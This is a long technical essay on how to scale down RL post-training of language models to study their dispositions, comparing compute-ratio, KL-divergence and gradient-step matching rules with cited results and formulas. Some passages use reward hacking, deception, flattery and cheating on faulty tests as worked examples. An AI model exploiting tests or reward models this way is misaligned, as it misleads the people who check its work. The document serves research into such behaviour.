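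Ignoring the small amount of compute used for SFT, a 20% share is a ratio of 0.25 between RL and pretraining compute, and a 28% share is a ratio of 0.39. The best ratio for a small model is therefore too low for a larger one. This doesn't rule out a constant ratio for miniatures, because a researcher builds a miniature to reproduce what happened in the large model, not to make the best use of the miniature's own compute. Equal ratios could change dispositions equally across model sizes even if the optimal ratio rises.

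The drift is also modest, with the best ratio growing by a factor of about 1.6 from 50 to 680 million parameters. In the worked example, the ratio rule and the token rule differ by a factor of 5,000. If the best ratio also preserved dispositions, a researcher who kept the ratio constant would make a fairly small error by comparison, at least over the range of sizes in the chess study. The result for the 20-million-parameter model is less reassuring, because its best ratio grew about ninefold, from 0.05 to 0.47, as its budget increased.

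The best share also depends on the outcome measured. When the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of sixteen attempts succeeded, RL barely helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. More pretraining was often the better use of compute. If two measures of success on the same puzzles favour different shares, the best share for puzzles is weak evidence about the best share for honesty or flattery.

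The chess results also conflict with the reasoning behind the ratio rule, which assumes that a model with more pretraining is harder to change and so needs more RL. In chess, more pretraining made RL more effective, so a model pretrained for longer would need less RL to gain the same number of points.

Both could be true, because RL in chess mostly pushes the model in the same direction as pretraining. Human games contain many good moves, and on easy puzzles RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured after SFT. Ji and colleagues instead trained their models in one direction and then in the opposite one. Training a model to be honest when its pretraining text is mostly honest might resemble the chess case, while training it to refuse requests that people in the text usually answer might resemble Ji and colleagues' experiments. For dispositions that pretraining already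 favours, the ratio rule would correct for pretraining in the wrong direction.

On the hard puzzles, however, RL sometimes brought out correct moves that had been very unlikely. It also strengthened wrong moves that had been likely from the start, so RL can entrench a habit from earlier training even when the habit earns no reward. For dispositions, this suggests that the content of the pretraining text matters as well as its quantity. A miniature with the right ratio but a different mixture of text could start with different habits and respond differently to the same RL.

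### What developers have disclosed

A researcher has to know a large model's ratio to copy it. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives GPU-hours for each stage of training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) compares the post-training of a coding model with the pretraining of its base. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) gives estimates for several other models. The table lists these figures in order, along with the share that Khatri and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

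| Model | Compute relative to pretraining | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.19% | SFT and RL, in GPU-hours |
| Early reasoning models such as o1 | about 1% | RL, estimated by Ord |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | RL, in GPU-hours |
| o3 | about 10% | RL, a hypothetical figure from Ord |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | RL, read by Ord from a chart by its developer, xAI |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% | All post-training, according to Cursor |
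| Composer 2.5 | about 570% | All training after the open base model, calculated from a share given by Cursor |

The figures vary by a factor of about 3,000, but they don't all measure the same thing. DeepSeek-V3 used 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training and about 2.66 million for pretraining. It gained some of its reasoning ability by training on output from DeepSeek-R1 models, and the 5,000 hours exclude the RL used to train those models. The o3 figure is only an example Ord uses to show how little compute a tenfold increase in RL could take when it starts from a low base.

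Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, another company's open model, and Cursor used 85% of the total compute for "additional training and RL". That is about 570% of the remaining compute, but Cursor's figure doesn't separate RL from the additional training. If much of that training was further pretraining on code, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute could be far below 570%. A researcher would have to decide whether to count such training as RL or as pretraining.

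DeepSeek's newer models also raise the question of how to count RL compute spent on models other than the final one. An unsigned comparison page, *DeepSeek V4*, puts post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, but it lists the amount for V4 as unspecified. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with SFT and RL, then combined their skills in a single model by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. The RL compute therefore shaped the final model only indirectly. Counting all of it would be right if distillation passes on dispositions in full, but it may not.

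The RL compute shares for closed models released in 2026 are unknown. Ord notes that AI companies are reluctant to disclose their RL compute and that OpenAI removed the absolute numbers from its charts for o1. In November 2025, he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but were probably close.

The ratio a company uses may also reflect its circumstances. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that scaling up post-training takes time because it requires extensive testing and high-quality data, and that OpenAI was under market pressure to release GPT-5. There is no reason to expect models built under such constraints to converge on a common ratio.

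This uncertainty matters a lot for studying current models. At the worked example's ratio of 0.87%, the miniature gets 13 million RL tokens. At a ratio of one to one, it would get 1.5 billion, or about 47,000 steps of 64 episodes. A sensible approach would be to train miniatures at several ratios between 1% and 100% and see whether the disposition being studied changes much. If it doesn't, the exact ratio in the large model matters less.

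### Compute that changes no weights

An obvious objection to the ratio rule is that much of RL compute goes into generating answers, which doesn't itself change the weights. In the chess experiments, generation and the reference model together took 40% of RL's FLOPs, and in *Divergent Paths* generation alone took 89%. It would be strange if a model's dispositions depended on the amount of compute used for steps that don't update its weights.

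Part of the answer is that pretraining also spends compute on a step that changes no weights. The forward pass takes a third of the FLOPs, and the backward pass depends on its results. Likewise, RL can't update the weights until the model has produced answers and a checker has scored them.

More importantly, leaving out generation often doesn't change how many RL tokens the miniature gets. If generation takes the same fraction of RL compute in the large run and the miniature, omitting it lowers both ratios by the same factor. The objection matters only when the fractions differ, for instance because the large run discards most of its episodes and the miniature doesn't.

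In that case, the researcher can count only the compute used for training. Both stages then take 6N FLOPs per token, and the ratio becomes the number of RL tokens trained on divided by the number of pretraining tokens. If the large run in the worked example trains on only one in 24 of the tokens it generates, matching training FLOPs gives the miniature about 550,000 RL tokens, instead of the 3.7 million it gets from matching total FLOPs.

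The smaller figure seems closer to the rule's purpose, but it needs one more correction. A miniature that keeps groups with identical rewards, which *Divergent Paths* discards, uses training compute on answers whose rewards provide no learning signal. If half of its groups are like this, only half of its 550,000 tokens are comparable to the tokens in the large run. It would be better to count only tokens from groups with mixed rewards, in both runs. The researcher can't calculate this corrected ratio before training starts, because it depends on how often the miniature succeeds.

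## The case for fixing the KL divergence from the base model

KL divergence measures how much training has changed the model's answers, whereas the ratio, step and data rules are based on what goes into training. Training two models to the same KL should therefore correct for differences in learning rate, batch size and algorithm, without having to work out how these combine.

The KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of answers, so researchers can calculate it in the same way for a model with 100 million parameters and one with 100 billion. The distance between a model's original and trained weights is much harder to compare across sizes, because larger models have more weights.

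KL also limits how far any behaviour can have changed, which a count of steps or tokens doesn't. If we sort a model's answers into deceptive and honest ones, the KL divergence between the new and old rates of deception can't exceed the KL divergence between the full distributions of answers, because sorting only discards information. For example, if the base model deceives the user once in 1,000 answers, and training has moved it by 0.1 nats per answer, the trained model deceives the user in fewer than 4% of its answers to the same prompts.

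### What predicts forgetting

The best-known evidence for KL comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared how much models forget under RL and SFT. For each task, they trained dozens of language models with different settings and no KL penalty. As RL improved accuracy on the new task, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed, while SFT improved accuracy but caused substantial forgetting. They repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm, training it to pick up a can and testing whether it could still open and close drawers.

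To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers needed far more training runs than they could do with language models, so they used their toy image-recognition task. A three-layer network first learned to label 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. This imitates language tasks, where many different answers can be right. The researchers then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

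They did this with RL and with SFT on several sets of labels, including one that gave every even digit the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1. They also tried 15 learning rates, the highest more than 300 times the lowest, which gave them about 500 trained networks per method, including copies saved during training. For each measure of how much a network had changed, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

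| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Activation change, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Forward KL accounted for nearly all the variation in forgetting, despite the wide range of learning rates and different training methods. The weight measures did much worse, because some networks changed a lot without forgetting and others forgot after small changes. The number of weights that change can also be misleading. Other researchers found that RL alters only a small share of a model's weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this in their own runs to a 16-bit number format that rounds small updates away. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer confined to a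 small share of the weights.

They also tested the idea by changing the SFT data. For each image, they calculated which labels would make the network always correct while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the original ones. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on data generated by an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the final model, not on the algorithm used to train it.

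This is strong evidence that KL predicts forgetting better than weight changes do, at least in this small network. But the comparison doesn't include the number of gradient steps, the amount of data or the compute used. The number of steps would probably have predicted forgetting poorly because the learning rates differed so much, but a miniature run can usually match the large run's training method more closely than these runs matched each other.

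In the language models, R² fell to 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates, noting that the fitted curve's errors average zero. This is weak support, because the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero.

They also examined model size, which matters more for miniatures. They trained models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters with SFT on science questions, and none of them reached high accuracy without losing existing skills. But they plotted old skills against new ones rather than against KL, so the results don't show whether a small and a large model forget equally at equal KL.

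### Exceptions in language models

*Retaining by Doing* found a weaker correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight-line fit. The study compared RL with SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and with SFT on the base model's own correct answers. Its tests of forgetting included two safety benchmarks, which are closer to measuring dispositions than most tests in this literature, but it averaged their scores with those from tests of skills such as mathematics.

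Detailed figures are available for two models, of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on three tasks. RL had a lower KL and less forgetting than SFT in every case. But between the two kinds of SFT, the run with the higher KL had less forgetting in four of the six comparisons. For example, when the larger model was trained on general knowledge, one SFT run had a KL of 3.0 nats and lost 14.0 percentage points on other tasks, while the other had a KL of 9.2 nats and lost 11.9 points.

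The RL runs are the most relevant to a miniature, since the goal is to compare RL in a small model with RL in a large one. Across these six runs, KL ranged from 0.4 to 70.6 nats, but the average performance loss on other tasks stayed between −0.6 and 1.6 points. The run with the highest KL had the loss of −0.6, which is a slight improvement. None of the runs forgot much, so there was little forgetting for KL to predict. Still, these results suggest that the overall correlation comes largely from the difference between RL and SFT. The KL estimates also used only 100 examples each, so some of the exceptions could be noise.

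*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tests the relation in models learning new facts from documents through several variants of fine-tuning, none of which involved RL. For two models and two sets of documents, it calculates the correlation between KL per token on the training data and the loss of skill in instruction following and mathematics.

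| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Synthetic news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Synthetic news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the biomedical documents, three of the four correlations are negative, so the models that moved further tended to forget less. However, each correlation comes from only six models, so it would have to be larger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None of the four is, so the results neither confirm nor refute the relation.

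The same study also found that ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that had improved most in post-training, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.98 in four models. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because both the earlier gain and the later loss are calculated from the same post-trained score, but they agree with Ji and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. If dispositions such as refusing harmful requests are similarly fragile, a model's total KL won't be enough to predict whether they survive, because it doesn't separate recently learned habits from old ones.

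### Reward as a function of KL

Older work relates KL to a model's scores and includes the most direct comparison of model sizes. Developers who train a model on human preferences usually first train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model is imperfect, so training the main model too hard to raise its scores can make it worse by human standards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when this happens.

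Because human judgements are expensive, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, in their place. It trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its proxy score kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell.

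Let d be the square root of the reverse KL from the initial policy. For RL, the gold score relative to that policy followed

R = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at ln d = α/β − 1. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so policies could move further before their gold scores began to fall.

The researchers then kept the proxy the same and compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold score, which indicates how far a policy is exploiting the proxy's flaws, was also nearly the same. Because exploiting a flawed reward is close to a disposition, these results are the best evidence that a KL budget could carry over from a small model to a large one. The larger policy had a lower KL after the same number of steps, which implies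 that it needed more steps to reach its peak and that matching steps would have stopped the two policies at different stages.

The larger policy, though, started with a higher gold score and gained less at the same KL. The result also rests on only two policies, one five times the size of the other. Gao and colleagues note that a more careful study of policy size could reveal trends they missed. They repeated the comparison with a proxy about 250 times larger and got similar results, but this varies the reward rather than the policy.

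Their other comparison undermines the claim that KL corrects for differences in algorithm. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the best, so the weights don't change. The resulting KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 nats for the best of 60,000. RL needed far more KL to achieve the same improvement, and its gold score also began to decline at a higher KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across algorithms. A miniature should therefore use the same RL algorithm as the large run, which is usually possible.

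The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, so one could try matching the rise in proxy score instead of KL. But a scaled-down run with a low success rate may never achieve the same rise, and if the checker only marks answers right or wrong, the success rate is the only score available to match.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the useful KL budget depends on the amount of data behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy can learn about them only from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and it may move at most K nats from the base policy. Its expected gain in true reward is then at most

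σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2aM)}),

where a is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

For any positive number t, the gain can't exceed K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), the part of the limit that depends on K. The other part comes from the number of comparisons, because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons support a budget of about 7 nats, and 300,000 support about 13.

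Two models with equal KL have the same limit on their gains only when we measure the gains in units of σ. If a large model's answers vary more in quality than a small model's, the large model can gain more from the same 2 nats. Also, if the miniature's reward model was trained on fewer comparisons, the miniature could reach the limit of its reward data while the large model was still improving. This second problem disappears when a reliable checker replaces the reward model.

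The experiments by Aouad and colleagues support the predicted effect of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest gold score rose roughly with the square root of ln M, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, although ln M itself fitted about as well in several settings. These fits concern M, so they aren't evidence about how reward depends on KL. They also used only one base policy, and selected or reweighted its answers instead of training it with RL, so whether one KL budget suits policies of different sizes remains an open question.

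### What success costs from a low base rate

The main objection to the KL rule is that the same improvement requires more KL when the base model rarely succeeds. Suppose that an answer from the base model succeeds with probability p. The smallest change that makes the model always succeed is to remove the failed answers and keep the successful ones in their original proportions. Each successful answer then becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so the reverse KL is

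KL(π||π0) = ln(1/p).

If the base model succeeds with probability p, the KL of a policy that always succeeds is ln(1/p) plus the divergence between that policy and the base model's successful answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this, and also prove that under idealised conditions a simple form of RL would converge to the closest always-successful policy, whose KL is ln(1/p). Real neural networks don't fully meet those conditions, so we should treat ln(1/p) as a minimum.

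Raising the success rate only part of the way, from p to s, costs at least

s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln[(1 − s)/(1 − p)].

The next table uses these formulas to compare models with different base rates. Its last column gives the highest success rate each could reach with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, the amount needed to go from 50% to 100%.

| Base success rate | Minimum KL to always succeed | Highest success rate with 0.69 nats |
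|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 nats | 100% |
| 50% | 0.7 nats | 100% |
| 10% | 2.3 nats | 58% |
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 28% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 nats | 16% |

Small models usually have lower base rates than large ones on the same task. If RL takes a large model from 50% to 100%, a miniature that starts at 1% can reach only 28% with the same KL, a gain of 27 points instead of 50. The miniature would need more than six times as much KL to reach 100%. With equal KL, the weaker model gains fewer points unless the stronger one started near 100%.

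Training the miniature only to the large model's KL divergence can also distort a disposition, even one that both models would end up sharing. Suppose 20% of each base model's answers are flattering, but 30% of its successful answers are. The large model succeeds half the time and the miniature once in 100 attempts. If RL keeps only successful answers, both models end up flattering the user 30% of the time, but the large model reaches that point at a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and the miniature at 4.6. If the researcher stops the miniature at 0.69 nats, it flatters the user in only 23% of its answers. The researcher would conclude that this kind of training barely encourages flattery, although it raises flattery by half in the large model.

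In this example, matching the success rate would have worked better than matching KL. This assumes that success is equally associated with flattery in both base models, which a researcher could check before training by sampling answers from each.

A less drastic solution is to give the miniature easier problems, chosen so that its base success rate equals the large model's. The minimum KL divergence needed for success is then the same for both. The researcher should compare the rates problem by problem, since a model that always solves half its problems and never solves the rest has the same average as one that solves every problem half the time. The second model can improve on every problem by sampling its own answers, but the first can't improve on any, because it already solves half of them every time and never samples a correct answer to the rest.

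Researchers could also split the measured KL into the minimum needed for the observed rise in success and a remainder. The remainder covers changes that the rise didn't require, which might include a new disposition. If the large model goes from 50% to 100% success and moves 2 nats in total, the remainder is 1.3 nats. A miniature that goes from 1% to 100% would need to move 5.9 nats in total to have the same remainder. Matching remainders is untested, and differences in answer length would affect the remainder as much as they affect total KL.

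### Prompts outside the training set

Another objection is that researchers usually measure KL on the training prompts, whereas a disposition matters on many others. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, argue formally that KL from the base model limits how much a model's average score can change on held-out tasks, provided that the score lies between 0 and 1. The best-known result of this kind is Pinsker's inequality, which in this setting is

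|change in average score| ≤ √(KL/2).

The KL divergence from the base model limits how much training can change the rate of any behaviour, such as deceiving the user. If KL is 0.02 nats per answer, the rate can't have changed by more than 10 percentage points. At 0.5 nats the limit is 50 points, and at 2 nats it is 100 points, which allows any change.

RL runs often exceed 2 nats of KL. Of the six RL runs with published KL values in *Retaining by Doing*, only two were below 2 nats, at 0.4 and 1.5. Pinsker's inequality still allows a behaviour's frequency to change by up to 45 percentage points in the first and 87 in the second. For a behaviour with a known base rate, the formula in the previous section gives a tighter limit, but it also becomes uninformative at high KL.

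The guarantee also applies only to the prompts on which the researcher measured KL, because Khan and colleagues assume that prompts come from a fixed evaluation distribution. KL on mathematics problems does not bound what the model does in a conversation about a user's business plan. Training on one kind of prompt can still change the model's answers to others, since all its answers depend on the same weights.

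Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on the new task predicted forgetting on unrelated ones, which they consider useful because nobody can list all the tasks a model might have learned before. But they acknowledge that they have no mechanistic explanation for this relation. Without one, it is hard to say when the relation will hold, and it may not hold in the biomedical results from Padmanabhan and colleagues.

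Their experiments with a KL penalty also gave mixed results. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic news lowered its mathematics score from 49.9% to 24.5%. With a penalty for moving away from the base model's outputs, the score still fell to 27.6%. The same penalty prevented nearly all of the loss in the 3-billion-parameter version. Because the penalty didn't hold KL at a chosen value, the experiments don't directly compare the models at equal KL, but they do suggest that a penalty setting that protects one model can fail to protect another.

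Even on the right kind of prompt, the average KL divergence can stay small when RL greatly changes a disposition that appears in only a few situations. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-targeted change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 gives the model an opportunity to deceive the user, and RL raises its rate of deception on those prompts from 0.1% to 100%. That adds 6.9 nats on each such prompt but only 0.007 nats to the average.

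Gao and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which a policy's KL rises through changes that improve neither its proxy score nor its gold score.

It would be better to measure KL on a separate set of prompts that could elicit the disposition, and to report it alongside KL on the training prompts. This takes little extra compute, since the researcher only has to sample answers and calculate their probabilities under two models. However, the researcher also has to make the same measurements on the large model, which an outsider can do only if the developer has released both the base and trained versions.

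### Penalties and early stopping

A researcher can bring a miniature to a chosen KL by training without a penalty and stopping when KL reaches the target. Another way is to add a penalty, β times the reverse KL, and adjust β until the policy settles at the target. The two methods can produce different policies even at the same KL.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy makes each answer's probability proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β). If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by exp(1/β). At β = 0.25, the odds rise 55-fold. A base success rate of 50% becomes 98% at a KL of 0.60 nats, while a rate of 1% becomes 36% at 0.99 nats. Using the same β for a large model and a miniature with different base success rates therefore doesn't give them the same KL.

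A weak penalty hardly limits KL in the long run. *Retaining by Doing* used β = 0.05 in its main experiments, which would multiply the odds of success by almost 500 million at the optimum. Even a model that initially succeeded once in 100 attempts would then succeed almost every time. Training usually ends well before the optimum, so the final KL depends on when training stops as well as on β.

Early stopping can distribute the same average KL across prompts differently from a KL penalty. Suppose the base model succeeds 50% of the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another. If an algorithm such as GRPO samples 16 answers per prompt, it has only a 15% chance of seeing a success on the hard prompt in any one step, and without one it learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt. A run without a penalty might therefore reach 100% on the easy prompt while still at 1% on the hard one, which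 gives an average KL of 0.35 nats. A penalised policy that settled at the same average KL would have success rates of about 94% and 13%.

A disposition that helps mainly on hard prompts would develop more in the penalised policy. For example, a model might have no reason to exploit a faulty test when it can solve the problem honestly. Two experimenters could therefore match the large run's KL equally well and still find different amounts of cheating.

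Some evidence suggests that the choice matters less for overall performance. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, gold score depended only on the KL reached, so the penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping early. But the policies weren't the same. At the same KL, penalised policies had higher proxy scores and so a wider gap between proxy and gold score, which is the sign of an exploited reward model. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

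*Retaining by Doing* compared RL with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one, and found a similar balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Neither study examined dispositions such as deception or flattery. Until someone does, the safest way to apply the KL rule is to match the large run's method as well as its final KL, using a penalty in the small run only if the large run had one.

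## The case for fixing the number of gradient steps

A model's weights change only at gradient steps, and only by a limited amount at each step. Most developers turn gradients into weight changes with Adam or its variant AdamW, optimizers that move each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Two thousand steps at a learning rate of 10^-6 therefore move no weight by much more than 0.002, however many answers the model writes.

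RL also needs repeated rounds of sampling, because some behaviours become common enough to reinforce only after earlier rounds have changed the model. Suppose a model reads the test file in 1% of its coding attempts, and in 1% of those it cheats by exploiting a flaw in the tests. It therefore cheats once in 10,000 attempts. If reading the tests also helps the model solve problems honestly, RL may first teach it to read them every time, after which it would cheat once in 100 attempts. One huge batch from the base model couldn't reproduce this, because every answer in the batch would come from a model that rarely reads the tests.

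Many RL algorithms use clipping to limit how far the policy can move in each round. With a common setting, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability up once it is 20% higher than when the model sampled the token. If this limit were strict, a behaviour that depends on one token would need at least 47 rounds to rise from 0.01% to 50%, and at least 9 to rise from 10% to 50%, however much data each round used. In practice, updates for other tokens can push a probability past the limit, and clipping has no effect when training takes only one step per batch.

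Cheng and colleagues give a theoretical reason to count steps. They consider a single problem and a policy with a separate adjustable score for every possible answer. After t steps with n sampled answers each, the expected shortfall from the best possible reward is at most on the order of

A/(nt) + B/t,

where A depends on sampling noise and B doesn't. More answers per step reduce only the part that comes from noise, while more steps reduce both.

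### How much one step does

The step rule works only if a step in the miniature makes as much progress as a step in the large run, and the first difficulty is that progress per step depends on batch size. When a gradient is mostly sampling noise, averaging over B answers makes the noise proportional to 1/√B. Adam divides the gradient by its typical recent size, which here is the size of the noise, so the useful part of each step is proportional to η√B, where η is the learning rate. If the researcher also raises η in proportion to √B, progress per step becomes proportional to B, and progress per answer stays the same.

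*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested this square-root rule on batches of 64 to 4,096 prompts, with eight answers to each prompt and one step per batch. For batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts, the learning curves plotted against the number of samples nearly coincided. Runs with 1,024 prompts per batch therefore made nearly the same progress as runs with 64 in a sixteenth of the steps. Larger batches did not follow the same curve, which the study links to noise no longer dominating the gradient.

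This is a serious problem for the step rule. If the same scaling held in the worked example, the miniature's 2,000 steps of 64 episodes would produce as much learning as about 31 steps of 4,096. The extrapolation is uncertain, because the experiment's smallest batch had 512 answers and its curves track how well the model learns the task, not its dispositions. But the result suggests that the number of steps becomes a separate limit only when batches are very large.

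Batch size can also affect final performance. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches learned more slowly for the same compute but levelled off at a higher pass rate. Runs with smaller batches stopped improving on other benchmarks while still improving on problems like those in training. Adjusting the learning rate may not remove these differences.

Another difficulty is that many algorithms take several gradient steps on each batch of answers. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) therefore distinguishes the amount of data per gradient step from the amount per round of sampling. When an algorithm takes eight steps on one batch, the last seven use answers from an outdated policy, so the eight steps aren't equivalent to eight rounds. A researcher who fixes the number of steps because behaviour builds up over rounds should match the number of rounds too. Some set-ups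 have no clear rounds to match, such as the one Khatri and colleagues preferred, which sends new weights to the machines while they are still generating answers.

### Updates too small to register

The choice of optimizer also changes what a step does to the weights. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2026) compared AdamW with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale the gradient for each weight. In RL, SGD performed as well as AdamW or better, yet it changed fewer than 0.02% of the weights, over 1,000 times fewer than AdamW did.

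Researchers disagree about why RL appears to change so few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this mainly to training on text the model is already likely to produce. A method that repeatedly samples answers and fine-tunes on the good ones left 69.4% of weights unchanged, compared with only 6.8% for DPO on text unlike the model's own.

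Shenfeld and colleagues instead blamed 16-bit rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains the effect in bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format in RL training. An update smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. A weight of 0.01 would have to change by about 4 × 10^-5 for the change to be recorded, but one Adam step at a learning rate of 10^-6 changes it by only about 10^-6. If the software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, the 16-bit version changes after about 40 steps in the same direction. Without such a copy, the weight may never change.

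*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding amplifies a real difference between RL and SFT. Using a test designed for bfloat16, it found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT typically left 0.6% to 18.8%. Since both kinds of training used the same format, rounding alone can't explain the gap. But learning rates might explain much of it, because smaller updates are more likely to be rounded away. Khatri and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10^-5 for SFT and 5 × 10^-7 for RL, a sixtyfold difference.

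For a miniature, the rounding matters in practice if it changes behaviour. It made no difference to performance in Shenfeld and colleagues' runs, but they didn't test dispositions. The share of changed weights would also be a poor substitute for the step count, because it differs a thousandfold between two optimizers that perform equally well, and because weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in the toy image task.

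### Learning rates for models of different widths

Model width, the number of units in each layer, affects how much a step changes the model's output. Adam moves each weight by about the same amount whether the layer is narrow or wide. But each unit in a wide layer adds up more inputs, so the small weight changes can combine into a larger change in the unit's output.

Maximal update parameterisation (µP) corrects for this by dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by their width. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes the aim as keeping the size of updates relative to weights stable as width grows. If the large model in the worked example is ten times as wide as the miniature, µP would give the miniature's hidden layers ten times the learning rate of the large model's.

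In pretraining, the method works fairly well. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) found that the best setting for a small model also suited a 10-billion-parameter model about 4,000 times larger, although a finer search showed that it drifted slightly with width. However, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs needed lower peak learning rates even under µP.

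Researchers also dispute why µP works. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that µP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, keeps updates comparable across widths. Weight decay can hardly do this in RL. At the settings Khatri and colleagues used, 7,400 steps of weight decay would shrink the weights by only about 0.004%.

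No one seems to have published a test of µP for RL that trains all of a model's weights. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports good results from a rule that sets the learning rate by layer width, but it used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Other researchers use one learning rate for every model size. For example, *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) gives a single rate of 10^-6 for models of up to 32 billion parameters. A researcher could instead measure how much KL divergence one step produces in the large model and tune the miniature's learning rate to match, but fixing the number of steps would then be close to fixing a KL budget.

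### How the base rate sets the pace

Even with equally powerful steps, two models can need very different numbers of them. Suppose a prompt allows two responses, and RL gives one a higher reward. Let p be the probability of the better-rewarded response and Δ the difference in reward. The model has an adjustable score, called a logit, for each response. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. On average, basic policy-gradient RL changes the logit θ of response i at the rate

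dθ_i/dt = π_i (r_i − average reward),

where π_i is the response's probability, r_i is its reward, and t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. A response's logit therefore rises faster the more its reward exceeds the average and the more often the model samples it.

The average reward is p times the better reward plus (1 − p) times the worse one. The better response beats this average by (1 − p)Δ, and the worse one falls short by pΔ. Multiplying by their probabilities shows that the two logits move in opposite directions, each at the rate Δp(1 − p), so the gap between them grows at 2Δp(1 − p). Under softmax, p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as this gap, so

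dp/dt = 2Δp²(1 − p)².

When p is small, growth is roughly proportional to p². The model rarely samples the behaviour, and a given change in logits also makes little difference to a small probability. Integrating from a base rate p0 to 50% gives the time required:

T = [1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)] / (2Δ).

The table gives this time for several base rates when the rewards are 1 and 0, so Δ = 1. It also gives the time under two idealised changes to the training method, and the reverse KL from the base model at the end.

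| Base rate | Basic updates | Normalised rewards | Adam | Reverse KL at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5,009 | 100 | 4.6 | 3.9 nats |
| 0.1% | 506 | 32 | 3.5 | 2.8 nats |
| 1% | 54 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 nats |
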